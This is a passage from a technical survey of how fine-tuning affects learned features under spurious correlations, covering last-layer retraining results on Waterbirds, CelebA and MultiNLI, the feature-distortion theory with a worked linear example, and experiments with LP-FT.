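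Kirichenko and colleagues also checked the features without retraining anything. They replaced the background of every test picture with plain gray and gave the pictures to the fine-tuned networks:

| Training pictures with a matching background | WGA, normal test pictures (%) | WGA, gray backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

When the background was removed, the network trained on biased pictures was only one point worse than the one trained on balanced pictures. Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background recognized the birds. Its bird and background features contribute almost independently to the output, so a misleading background can outweigh a correctly recognized bird.

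The new head should be trained on examples that the encoder has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the training data, worst-group accuracy reached only 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments, compared with 88.3% and 70.1% for held-out data, probably because the encoder had memorized the few minority examples in the training set. When they kept the training set's minority groups out of encoder training and used them only to fit the new head, accuracy rose to 89.0% and 66.5%.

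Part of the improvement could come from refitting on new data rather than from balancing the groups. Hill and colleagues suspected that an encoder's features cluster tightly around the class averages on the training data but not on held-out data, which would give a head fitted on held-out data an advantage. They found no such clustering within the usual number of training epochs, and their other experiments suggested that group balance explained the improvement instead. A useful control for the test is to fit a new head on unbalanced held-out data. If this head already scores much higher than the old one, something other than the shortcut was wrong with the old head.

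### Crossing pretraining with fine-tuning

Kirichenko and colleagues compared encoders with and without ImageNet pretraining, and with and without fine-tuning on the target data, to see where the useful features come from. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the original head and with a retrained one.

| ResNet-50 encoder | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 74.9 → 92.9 | 46.9 → 88.3 |
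| Pretrained, never fine-tuned | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Trained on the target data from random weights | 6.9 → 53.9 | 39.8 → 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from pretraining. A pretrained encoder that was never trained on the dataset reached 88.7%, so fine-tuning could add little. An encoder trained from random weights reached only 53.9%, slightly better than guessing between two labels. The training set is too small for a network to learn to recognize birds from scratch, so this encoder lacked the core features and rebalancing its head could not help much.

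CelebA shows the opposite pattern. Its training set is over thirty times as large, and the encoder trained on it from random weights reached 85.0%, only 3.3 points below the one that was pretrained and then fine-tuned. The pretrained encoder without fine-tuning was 15.2 points below the fine-tuned one. ImageNet's categories are mostly objects and animals, so features learned from it may represent hair color less well than they represent birds. Freezing the pretrained encoder to protect it from the shortcut would have given a worse result than fine-tuning it, even with a retrained head.

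Pretraining followed by fine-tuning gave the best features on both datasets, even though the fine-tuning data was biased. The biased images were useful for training the encoder. When Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the entire pretrained network on the small balanced validation set alone, worst-group accuracy was 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Accuracy was about four points higher on each when they trained the encoder on the large biased set and only the head on the balanced one.

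### Stronger pretrained models

A ResNet-50's pretrained features may be too limited for fine-tuning to do them much harm. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) therefore applied the test to a wide range of image models, including vision transformers and convolutional networks of several sizes. They fine-tuned 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of two harder datasets, one of satellite images and one of chest X-rays.

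On every dataset except the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy with a retrained head rose roughly linearly with average accuracy, so the models that did best on data like the training data also had the best features for the minority groups. With the original heads, the relation was much weaker. On Waterbirds, many models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy with an original head was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with lower average accuracy than the larger ConvNeXt models.

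This finding means that anyone who plans to retrain the head can choose a fine-tuned encoder by its average accuracy, which requires no group labels. Average accuracy is a poor way to choose a model whose head won't be retrained.

The best results came from ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-22k (a close relative of ImageNet-21k) and then trained on ImageNet-1k. With ordinary fine-tuning and a retrained head, it reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. With its original head, it had scored 88.9% on Waterbirds, so retraining the head removed about three quarters of the errors. Vision transformers showed no advantage over convolutional networks of similar average accuracy.

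The direct test for damage compares the features before and after fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues repeated this comparison on MultiNLI with BERT and DeBERTa, a newer pretrained language model.

| Model and benchmark | Retrained head, before fine-tuning (%) | Retrained head, after fine-tuning (%) | Change in the features (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 88.2 | 92.9 | +4.7 |
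| ConvNeXt Large (ImageNet-22k only), Waterbirds | 94.0 | 94.3 | +0.3 |
| BERT-Base, MultiNLI | 37.4 | 73.8 | +36.4 |
| BERT-Large, MultiNLI | 34.4 | 76.6 | +42.2 |
| DeBERTa-Base, MultiNLI | 58.5 | 82.3 | +23.8 |
| DeBERTa-Large, MultiNLI | 61.8 | 84.8 | +23.0 |

If full fine-tuning destroyed the core features of a strong model, the change would be negative, and most negative for the models that started with the best features. None of the six changes is negative. Every model's features improved on CelebA and on the satellite and X-ray images, while most models' features changed little on Waterbirds.

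The two Waterbirds rows also show that a negative interaction between fine-tuning and model size is not enough to establish damage. ConvNeXt Large leads the ResNet-50 by 5.8 points before fine-tuning and by only 1.4 afterwards, an interaction of −4.4 points. The sign is negative, as expected under the pessimistic view, but the lead shrank because the ResNet-50 improved, while ConvNeXt Large lost nothing. The sign also differs between model families. On MultiNLI, going from Base to Large gives an interaction of +5.8 points for BERT and −0.8 for DeBERTa.

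Waterbirds is easy for a model pretrained on ImageNet-22k because many of its bird species are also ImageNet-22k categories. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using it as the main measure of how well a model learns features. On MultiNLI, a frozen BERT scored only slightly above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so it had few useful features for fine-tuning to damage. CelebA is more informative because the best frozen encoder reached 88.3%, which left room for both improvement and damage. The best fine-tuned encoder reached 92.2%.

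These results do not address the loss that Kumar and colleagues measured on unfamiliar kinds of images.

### Damage that the test does detect

The test can also show that fine-tuning damaged the features. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on MultiNLI with increasing weight decay. With no weight decay, a retrained head reached 73.8%. At a strength of 10 it reached 39.9%, about the same as with the encoder before fine-tuning, and at 100 it reached 3.2%. The strongest setting had presumably erased most of what BERT learned in pretraining, which retraining the head could not restore.

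The late collapse that LaBonte and colleagues saw under upsampling looks different under the same test. Izmailov and colleagues also balanced the classes by upsampling, and compared the end of training with an early stopping point chosen by worst-group validation accuracy:

| Class upsampling | WGA, original head (%) | WGA, retrained head (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, stopped early | 76.8 | 89.6 |
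| CelebA, full training | 46.1 | 88.3 |
| CivilComments, stopped early | 78.9 | 76.9 |
| CivilComments, full training | 63.4 | 78.5 |

After long training, the original heads lost 31 points on CelebA and 16 on CivilComments, but the features hardly changed. In the tests of ordinary training, five epochs or fewer gave nearly the best features on every dataset, and further epochs did not harm them.

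Group DRO also seems to help mainly by improving the head. On Waterbirds, it scored 90.7% with its original head, against 68.9% for ordinary training. With retrained heads, ordinary training scored slightly higher, at 91.1% against 89.9%.

### Evidence that the encoder changes too

Biased training may have changed the encoder even if a new head performs well. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to a shortcut. They fine-tuned pairs of networks on the same images, one with clean data, in which the spurious attribute was uninformative, and one with biased data. They then built hybrids in which some layers learned from clean data and the rest from biased data, and trained all the parts side by side.

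Two of the hybrids divide the network into encoder and head. Writing err(encoder, head) for the error rate on clean test images, they define

core features forgotten by the encoder = err(biased, clean) − err(clean, clean)

spurious features promoted by the encoder = err(biased, biased) − err(clean, biased)

The first quantity is the extra error that remains when a biased encoder gets a head trained on clean data, a procedure much like last-layer retraining. The table shows the results on Waterbirds when 127 of every 128 training images had a background that matched the bird. The middle column is derived from the shares that Tsoy and Konstantinov report.

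| Model | Clean encoder and head, error (%) | Biased encoder, clean head (%) | Biased encoder and head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 2.0 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| VGG-11 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.8 | 2.8 | 10.9 |

A clean head removed between two thirds and four fifths of the extra error. The rest came from the encoder, mostly from its last block of layers. Biased training therefore leaves an encoder with weaker core features than clean training would.

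Surprisingly, a head trained on biased data made almost no extra errors on Waterbirds when the encoder had learned from clean data. The head's reliance on the background therefore depended on an encoder that had made the background easy to use. On CelebA, the head accounted for somewhat more of this effect, up to 17.5% with ConvNeXt-T. One can repair the damage by changing only the head, but the encoder also helped create the shortcut.

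Izmailov and colleagues also trained new heads to predict the spurious attribute instead of the label. On MultiNLI, fine-tuning BERT-Base raised the worst-group accuracy of predicting negation from 69.9% to 83.6%, so both the core and the spurious features became easier to decode. On CelebA, fine-tuning made gender harder to decode from many of the models.

Tsoy and Konstantinov compare the biased encoder with one fine-tuned on clean data, so their results do not show that fine-tuning made an encoder worse than its pretrained starting point. Their "forgetting" includes core features that the biased encoder never learned. They also used only small models and a stronger bias than in the usual Waterbirds dataset, and they measured average error rather than worst-group accuracy. Within those limits, their results are good evidence that the problem is not only in the classifier head.

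With texture bias, for example, most of the problem lies in the encoder. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining its head on images with altered textures. A network trained on such images from the start reached 81.4%.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for a shortcut inside a ViT-Base/16 on chest X-rays and found an attention head that concentrated on the text stamped in the corner, such as a hospital code. An attention head is a component of a transformer that determines how much each image patch draws on the others, and is unrelated to the classification head. The head they found attended to the corner more than twice as strongly as to the lungs in 61.5% of 200 images. When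 they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the attention to the lungs in those images rose by about half.

They then fine-tuned all the layers on X-rays for 15 epochs, after which the share of affected images was 62.5%. Of the 123 images affected before, 121 remained affected. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that fine-tuning does not remove the behavior and may entrench it. The first claim follows from their data. The second has less support, because the number of affected images rose by only two and the average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

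The attention head already responded to corner text before the model had trained on any X-rays, so this is a case of a spurious feature surviving fine-tuning and isn't evidence about the loss of core features. It is also unclear whether the classifier relies on the text. In a separate X-ray classifier, switching off this attention head changed 4.9% of the predictions on affected images and 5.2% on the others. Switching off two more attention heads still showed no difference between the two kinds of image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute this to other components carrying the same information, but the result would be the same if the classifier made little use of that information. Measuring worst-group accuracy on X-rays with and without text, before and after retraining the last layer, would help decide between these explanations.

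### Limits of the test

Last-layer retraining requires someone to know the spurious attribute and label it in a held-out set. A few hundred examples may be enough, as on Waterbirds, but they must include every group. The chest X-ray data that Izmailov and colleagues used had no healthy patients with a chest drain, so they could not build a balanced set. They fitted the new head on all the validation data instead, and the improvement was small.

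Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, needs fewer labels. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

β · exp(−γ p)

where p is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the correct label, β is one divided by the number of examples in the class, and γ sets how strongly the method favors mistakes. With γ = 4, an example at p = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one at p = 0.95 in the same class. Since the model's mistakes are mostly minority examples, this balances the groups indirectly, which Hill and colleagues identify as the main reason AFR works. As a diagnostic, it is informative in only one direction. A large improvement shows that the old head was at fault, but a small one could mean either that the features are poor or that the weights did not balance the groups.

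The test also detects only information that a linear head can use, so information that needs a nonlinear classifier counts as lost. It can miss linearly usable information too. Holstege and colleagues found that ordinary probes favor high-variance directions, and this preference can make a retrained head give too little weight to core features with low variance. Rescaling each feature separately does not fully solve this, because the features remain correlated, but whitening improved heads retrained on balanced data too.

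High accuracy with a new head doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the encoder the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, then fitted a new head on its features to distinguish 7 from 9. The new head was 92.5% accurate, although the network had never had to learn that distinction. This is another reason to compare the encoder before and after fine-tuning.

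When the shortcut is perfect and much simpler than the real task, the network can fail to learn the features for the real task at all. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half, and the digit always matched the label during training. A new head trained on the network's features could not reliably tell cars from trucks. When the digit did not match the label in 1% of the training images, a new head could tell them apart almost as well as a network trained without the digits.

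The test does not change the deployed model, which keeps making the same mistakes until someone replaces its head with the retrained one. On Waterbirds, this replacement lowers average accuracy by 3.9 points when the background is as predictive in deployment as it was in training.

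## Linear probing followed by fine-tuning, and the theory of feature distortion

The claim that full fine-tuning damages good features comes mainly from Kumar and colleagues, who proved it for a simple linear network and proposed linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) as a remedy. But experiments with last-layer retraining show that core features usually survive fine-tuning on spurious-correlation benchmarks. The proof's assumptions explain how both findings can be right.

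### The linear model

The network in the proof has two linear layers:

f(x) = v · Bx

The encoder B turns an input x of d numbers into k features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction. A typical case would have 10,000 input numbers, 100 features, and training examples that span 5,000 of the input dimensions. The correct answer is itself a linear function, w\* · x. Training minimizes the squared error by gradient descent with very small steps.

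In each step, a training example xᵢ with label yᵢ changes the encoder by an amount proportional to

(yᵢ − v · Bxᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

The factor in parentheses is the current error on that example. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training example, the change in its features is a multiple of v(xᵢ · u), which is zero. The features of u therefore keep their pretrained values however long training runs, while the features of inputs like the training data change. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. It causes errors because the same head has to work with both the changed and the unchanged features.

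### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the correct weights are (1, 1), so the right answer is their sum. The pretrained encoder produces a single feature, with B = (1, 1)/√2. This encoder is perfect, because multiplying its output by √2 always gives the right answer. The training set is the single point (1, 0), with label 1, so the second direction never appears in training.

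Linear probing keeps B fixed and needs v/√2 = 1. The solution is v = √2, which gives the weights (1, 1).

Full fine-tuning, started from a head of zero, changes v and the first entry of B, b₁, at the same time. If e = 1 − vb₁ is the current error, their rates of change are

dv/dt = 2e b₁ and db₁/dt = 2e v

so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate. The second entry of B stays at 1/√2. The quantity v² − ‖B‖² therefore keeps its initial value of 0 − 1 = −1, which means that v² = b₁² − 1/2. Training ends when vb₁ = 1. Solving the two equations gives b₁ = 1.13 and v = 0.88.

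| Method | Head v | Encoder B | Final weights | Error on the unseen point (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.88 | (1.13, 0.71) | (1, 0.62) | 0.38 |
| LP-FT | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) | 0 |

All three methods fit the training point exactly. Under full fine-tuning, the encoder did part of the fitting, so the head stopped at 0.88. The second entry of B did not grow to make up for the smaller head, so the prediction in that direction was too low. LP-FT started fine-tuning with v = √2, where the error was already zero, so neither the head nor the encoder moved.

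A bad encoder can reverse the ranking. With B = (1, 2)/√5, probing ends at (1, 2) and is off by 1 on the unseen point. Full fine-tuning ends at (1, 0.85) and is off by 0.15, because it shrinks a weight that was too large. LP-FT starts from the probe's solution, which already fits the training point, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights and its error is also 1.

### The lower bound

The main theorem says that at every moment of fine-tuning,

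√(error on shifted data) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ | how strongly the test inputs cover their least common direction | 1 |
| θ | largest angle between the directions the encoder uses and the directions missing from training | 45° |
| k | number of features | 1 |
| φ | how far the initial head is from the correct one | 2 |
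| ‖w\*‖ | length of the correct weight vector | 1.41 |
| ε | how far the pretrained encoder is from a perfect one | 0 |

Formally, σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs. It is 1 in the example if these cover both directions equally. The head error is defined by φ² = |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|, where v₀ is the initial head and v\* the correct one. With these values the bound is 0.24, and the actual error was 0.38. (The example has one dimension too few for the theorem's formal conditions, but the inequality holds there anyway.)

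The term φ explains why a probed head helps. A random or zero head is usually far from the correct one, so φ is large. If the head starts out correct, φ = 0 and the guaranteed error disappears.

The angle θ matters for spurious correlations. If the training data fully covers even one direction that the encoder uses, cos θ is zero and so is the theorem's lower bound on error. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a stronger version holds, with the smallest angle in place of the largest, but did not prove it.

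The theorem is more useful for showing that damage occurs than for predicting its size. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so dividing by √k makes the bound about 45 times smaller. With a poor encoder, ε is large enough to make the bracket negative, and the theorem is then uninformative. A worse encoder does not raise the bound, because its errors can cancel those of fine-tuning, as they did with the encoder (1, 2)/√5.

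The proof relies on the link between head and encoder shown in the worked example. The features have not changed in the unseen directions, so the network can be right there only if its head is close to the correct one. A head that starts far from the correct one must change a lot to get there, which also changes the features of the training data a lot and causes errors on that data. At every step, the network is therefore wrong either in the unseen directions or on the training data, so early stopping can't solve the problem.

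Kumar and colleagues prove that the error of linear probing on shifted data becomes negligible relative to that of full fine-tuning as the encoder approaches a perfect one. On data like the training data, full fine-tuning does better whenever the encoder is imperfect, because it can correct the features. Their result for LP-FT is weaker. They show that it makes no error on shifted data if the encoder is perfect, but probing alone makes none then either, so the support for adding the fine-tuning stage comes from experiments.

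### Results on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, in which the test data has the same labels as the training data but comes from a different source. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for the four shifts with ImageNet as the training data, and ResNet-50 encoders for the other six. They chose all settings by accuracy on validation data from the same source as the training data.

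| Method | Average accuracy on data like the training data (%) | Average accuracy on shifted data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

LP-FT had the best average in both columns. The results for the six shifts that do not start from ImageNet differ considerably:

| Training data → test data | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probing (%) | LP-FT (%) |
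|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos → STL, a different photo collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of it | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30: some subtypes of a class → other subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17: black and sloth bears → brown and polar bears, and so on | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet: sketches → photos, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
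| Satellite images: North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

DomainNet alone accounts for about a third of the average gap between full fine-tuning and probing, which shrinks from 6.9 to 5.0 points without it. Full fine-tuning also did worse than probing on new DomainNet sketches (84.5% versus 89.4%), so the shift alone does not explain its poor results on this dataset. The DomainNet training set is fairly small, at about 20,000 images.

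Stopping early did not make full fine-tuning as accurate as linear probing. Even with the stopping time and learning rate chosen by accuracy on the shifted test data, which nobody could do in practice, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

They also measured how far the features of Living-17 images moved. Under full fine-tuning, the average distance was 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for the unfamiliar subtypes. Under LP-FT, the distances were 0.0011 and 0.0009, so starting from a probed head reduced feature change by a factor of almost 20. The evidence for distortion in the strict sense is weaker. In the linear model, features in unseen directions do not move at all, but under full fine-tuning the features of unfamiliar animals moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. A real shift only partly involves unseen directions, since animals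 such as polar bears and black bears have a lot in common.

The exceptions, where full fine-tuning beat probing, fit the theory. Two were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble their training sets. The third was Living-17, by 71% to 66%, when the encoder came from MoCo-v1, an older pretraining method whose features are weaker than those of the MoCo-v2 encoder in the table.

### What the theory predicts for larger models

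Kumar and colleagues expect the gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning on shifted data to widen as pretrained features improve, so they expect their findings to matter more as pretraining scales up. A better encoder improves a probe on both in-distribution and shifted data, but full fine-tuning replaces part of that encoder and so loses some of the improvement.

The two MoCo encoders illustrate this on Living-17:

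| Accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes | MoCo-v1 (%) | MoCo-v2 (%) | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 66 | 82 | 16 | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning | 71 | 78 | 7 | 23% |

The interaction is −9 points. It is negative on both measures, and the ranking of the methods flips, so the choice of measurement scale cannot explain it. But the two encoders differ in how they were pretrained, not in size, and the test images show unfamiliar animals rather than misleading backgrounds.

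A later paper with the same first author complicates the prediction about size. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all layers, and with AdamW. They tested the fine-tuned models on five shifts, including Waterbirds. They label their Waterbirds metric out-of-distribution accuracy, but it is probably worst-group accuracy, since they compare it directly with the 89.3% worst-group accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues reported.

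| Full fine-tuning of CLIP | Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 → ViT-L/14 (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 62.5 → 65.0 | 67.9 → 66.8 |
| AdamW | 71.9 → 85.2 | 76.0 → 82.2 |
| SGD with the first layer frozen | 73.7 → 84.7 | 75.9 → 83.0 |

The larger model's advantage nearly vanished with SGD, as the pessimistic view predicts, but with AdamW it was 13 points on Waterbirds. The SGD average is uncertain because the smaller model's DomainNet accuracy had a confidence interval of ±18 points, but the Waterbirds results show the same contrast between optimizers.

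The cause seems to be the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors and holds less than 1% of the weights. In models pretrained with AdamW, its gradients are much larger than those of the other layers, so SGD changes it too much. Fine-tuning can therefore lose the benefit of a larger model, but freezing this layer recovered most of the lost performance, and using a different optimizer avoided most of the loss.

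For the same two encoders, Zhu and colleagues found that an ordinary probe did no better on Waterbirds with the larger one (66.5% and 65.9%). Combining the two papers gives an interaction of about +14 points with AdamW and +3 with SGD. The papers used different training settings, so the exact values mean little, but both are positive, whereas the interaction for the two MoCo encoders on unfamiliar animals was negative.

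### Are minority groups unseen directions?

The theorem concerns directions absent from the training data, but the Waterbirds training set contains 240 minority images. The linear model can show how much difference these images make, though Kumar and colleagues did not analyze this case.

Let the first input number describe the bird and the second the background, with +1 for water and −1 for land. The correct weights are (1, 0), and the pretrained encoder is already B = (1, 0). Suppose every training image has a matching background, so the only inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A waterbird on land, (1, −1), is perpendicular to the line through these two points, so this minority group lies in a direction unseen in training. Linear probing recovers (1, 0). Full fine-tuning from a zero head ends at (0.85, 0.15), which shifts some weight from the bird to the background, as the theory predicts.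 The fine-tuned model still classifies the waterbird on land correctly, with an output of 0.71 instead of 1.

If the training set also includes a single waterbird on land, the data covers both directions, and only (1, 0) fits it exactly. Full fine-tuning and linear probing both reach that solution, so feature distortion can't explain any errors.

Real networks do make errors on minority groups after training on such examples, but for a different reason. They can memorize the few examples, which the linear model with two inputs cannot.

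*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It finds that pretraining can help when a shift requires a model to extrapolate beyond its training data, but not when failures come from biases within that data. In a linear model, this is because training preserves the starting weights only in directions that the training data does not constrain. The claim about biases is too strong as a general rule, since Ghosal and colleagues found that better pretraining doubled a fine-tuned transformer's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Still, the paper supports treating poor performance on unfamiliar images and poor performance on minority groups as separate problems.

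The theory's remedy also assumes that probing yields a good head, which a shortcut can prevent. Suppose the encoder passes on both numbers unchanged, and every training background matches its bird. A probe trained from zero then ends at (0.5, 0.5), which relies equally on bird and background, so its output for a waterbird on land is zero. Since this head fits the training data, the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing, and the classifier still can't classify that bird even though its features are preserved.

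Something similar happens with real encoders. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (Zhang and Ré, 2022) trained ordinary probes on a frozen CLIP ResNet-50. Their worst-group accuracy was 7.9% on Waterbirds, down from 36.6% with zero-shot classification, and 11.9% on CelebA, down from 74.0%. LP-FT would start its fine-tuning stage from heads like these. The later paper by Zhu and colleagues reports the same two probe figures, probably from the same measurements.

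Training can damage features on spurious-correlation benchmarks under some conditions. *Freeze then Train* (2022) compared encoders before and after ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA, each time fitting a new head on balanced data. The experiments added noise to make the core features less predictive of the training labels. With more noise, training improved the encoder less, and on Waterbirds a large amount of noise made training harmful. Distortion is therefore a greater concern with badly labeled data than the usual benchmarks suggest.

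### LP-FT on Waterbirds

There are very few measurements of LP-FT by worst-group accuracy. The most useful is a small comparison in the appendix of Kumar, Shen and colleagues, who applied it to a CLIP ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds:

| Optimizer | Full fine-tuning (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 62.5 | 67.3 |
| AdamW | 71.9 | 68.2 |
| SGD with the first layer frozen | 73.7 | 75.9 |

Linear probing alone scored 60.4%, below all six results in the table, although it usually beat full fine-tuning on the ten shifts.

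LP-FT helped in two cases and hurt in one. The 4.8-point gain with SGD is smaller than the ±5.0-point confidence interval on ordinary fine-tuning with SGD. The LP-FT models also come from the last epoch, while the others come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. In these figures, the choice of optimizer matters more than the probing stage. Averaged over all five shifts, LP-FT raised accuracy from 67.9% to 75.0% with SGD but made little difference with AdamW (76.0% and 75.7%).

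One variation would be to start fine-tuning from a head that does not rely on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% on Waterbirds with a head trained on group-balanced data and an encoder that had never trained on the dataset. It is an open question whether such a head would keep its advantage after all the weights were fine-tuned on the biased data.

### Shortcuts that remain after LP-FT

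The best evidence that full fine-tuning can make a model rely on a shortcut again comes from an artificial dataset. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation Using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit. The photograph determined the label, but each class was paired with its own digit in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Neural networks tend to prefer simple features to complex ones (simplicity bias), and a digit is much simpler than a photograph.

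They adapted a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 and tested it on STL photographs. In one test the digits still matched the class, and in the other they were random, so about nine in ten did not match the class.

| Method | Random digits, after training with 95%, 99%, 100% matching (%) | Matching digits, same order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1, 78.6, 77.0 | 91.6, 93.9, 95.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.2, 36.3, 27.0 | 98.1, 99.3, 97.9 |
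| LP-FT | 84.2, 78.1, 75.5 | 97.9, 94.8, 95.9 |
| Training from random weights | 18.2, 12.0, 10.6 | 91.2, 96.0, 94.4 |

Full fine-tuning relied far more on the digits than probing did, and its accuracy dropped sharply as counterexamples became rarer. Starting from a probed head prevented most of this. With 95% matching, LP-FT beat probing by five points. With 99% and 100%, the fine-tuning stage slightly reduced accuracy, leaving LP-FT just behind probing.

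Neither probing nor LP-FT removed the shortcut. The difference between the two tests, which shows how much a model depends on the digits, was 12 to 18 points for probing and 14 to 20 for LP-FT.

These results support the pessimistic view more strongly than any Waterbirds result, but they do not show that fine-tuning destroyed the features, because Trivedi and colleagues did not retrain the heads afterwards. On a similar dataset of digits and vehicles, a new head recovered the vehicle features almost completely when 1% of the training images broke the pattern. Much of the damage from full fine-tuning may have been in the head here as well.

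Since LP-FT stays close to the probe's solution, Trivedi and colleagues tried to improve the probing step in three ways:

- Virtual adversarial training shifts each image's features slightly in the direction that changes the prediction most, and trains the head to give the same prediction anyway.
- Uncertainty-driven perturbation shifts the features toward the point where the head is least certain, and trains on the result.
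- A "soup" trains several sparse heads together and averages their weights.

On the digit dataset, these changes raised accuracy with random digits by at least two points over ordinary LP-FT. On real data, accuracy barely changed for Living-17 and DomainNet, but when CIFAR-10 was the training data, virtual adversarial training raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0% on shifted data and from 69.2% to 74.4% on images with artificial corruptions such as blur.

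The encoder moved about as far from its pretrained state as under ordinary LP-FT, with CIFAR-10 similarity scores of 0.784 and 0.785, where 1 means unchanged features. The improvement therefore came from where fine-tuning started rather than from less feature change, so limiting distortion is only part of the problem. The paper argues that a head that already has a low loss based on simple features leaves little gradient to develop complex ones. It therefore recommends changing the probing step, since a correction applied only during fine-tuning may come too late. None of these experiments reports worst-group accuracy.

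The paper also repeated some of the original distribution-shift tests. Probing again clearly beat full fine-tuning on Living-17 and DomainNet. On STL, however, full fine-tuning won by more than three points, whereas Kumar and colleagues had found probing 2.7 points ahead with the same kind of encoder. Moderate differences between the two methods evidently depend on training details. LP-FT, for example, gave acceptable results only with very small learning rates in the second stage and frozen batch-normalization parameters.

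### Why LP-FT changes language models less

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the theory beyond linear encoders. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which treats a network as linear in its weights for small changes around the starting point. After a short period of fine-tuning, the features of an input x have changed by

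η Σ Θ(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, V is the head at the start of fine-tuning, and δᵢ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities for training example i. Θ measures how strongly a step on example i affects the features of x.

The formula shows two reasons why LP-FT changes features less. First, most predictions are nearly right after probing, so δᵢ is small. Second, the head is much larger. Doubling V doubles the feature change per step but quadruples its effect on the output, because the gradient passes through the head on the backward pass and the changed features pass through it again on the forward pass. A network with a larger head therefore needs a smaller change in features to produce the same change in output.

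Linear probing greatly increases the norm of the head. On RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, the norm rose from 0.78 to 31.0 with probing and stayed at 0.78 with full fine-tuning. When Tomihari and Sato scaled the head up or down before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. Larger heads also make the model overconfident, but dividing its outputs by a constant after training can correct this. On RTE, this reduced the largest gap between confidence and accuracy from 64% to 14%.

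Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model of BERT's size, on 13 classification datasets. LP-FT outperformed full fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted data, but none of the datasets was a spurious-correlation benchmark. The theory covers only one pass of training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approximation to larger models to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will work.

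The formula suggests an untested consequence for minority groups. Each training example counts in proportion to δᵢ, and after ordinary probing the largest errors are mostly on minority examples, so the network would begin the second stage of LP-FT by learning mainly from those examples, much as if they had been given extra weight. This could strengthen the core features, or it could make the network memorize the few minority examples sooner.

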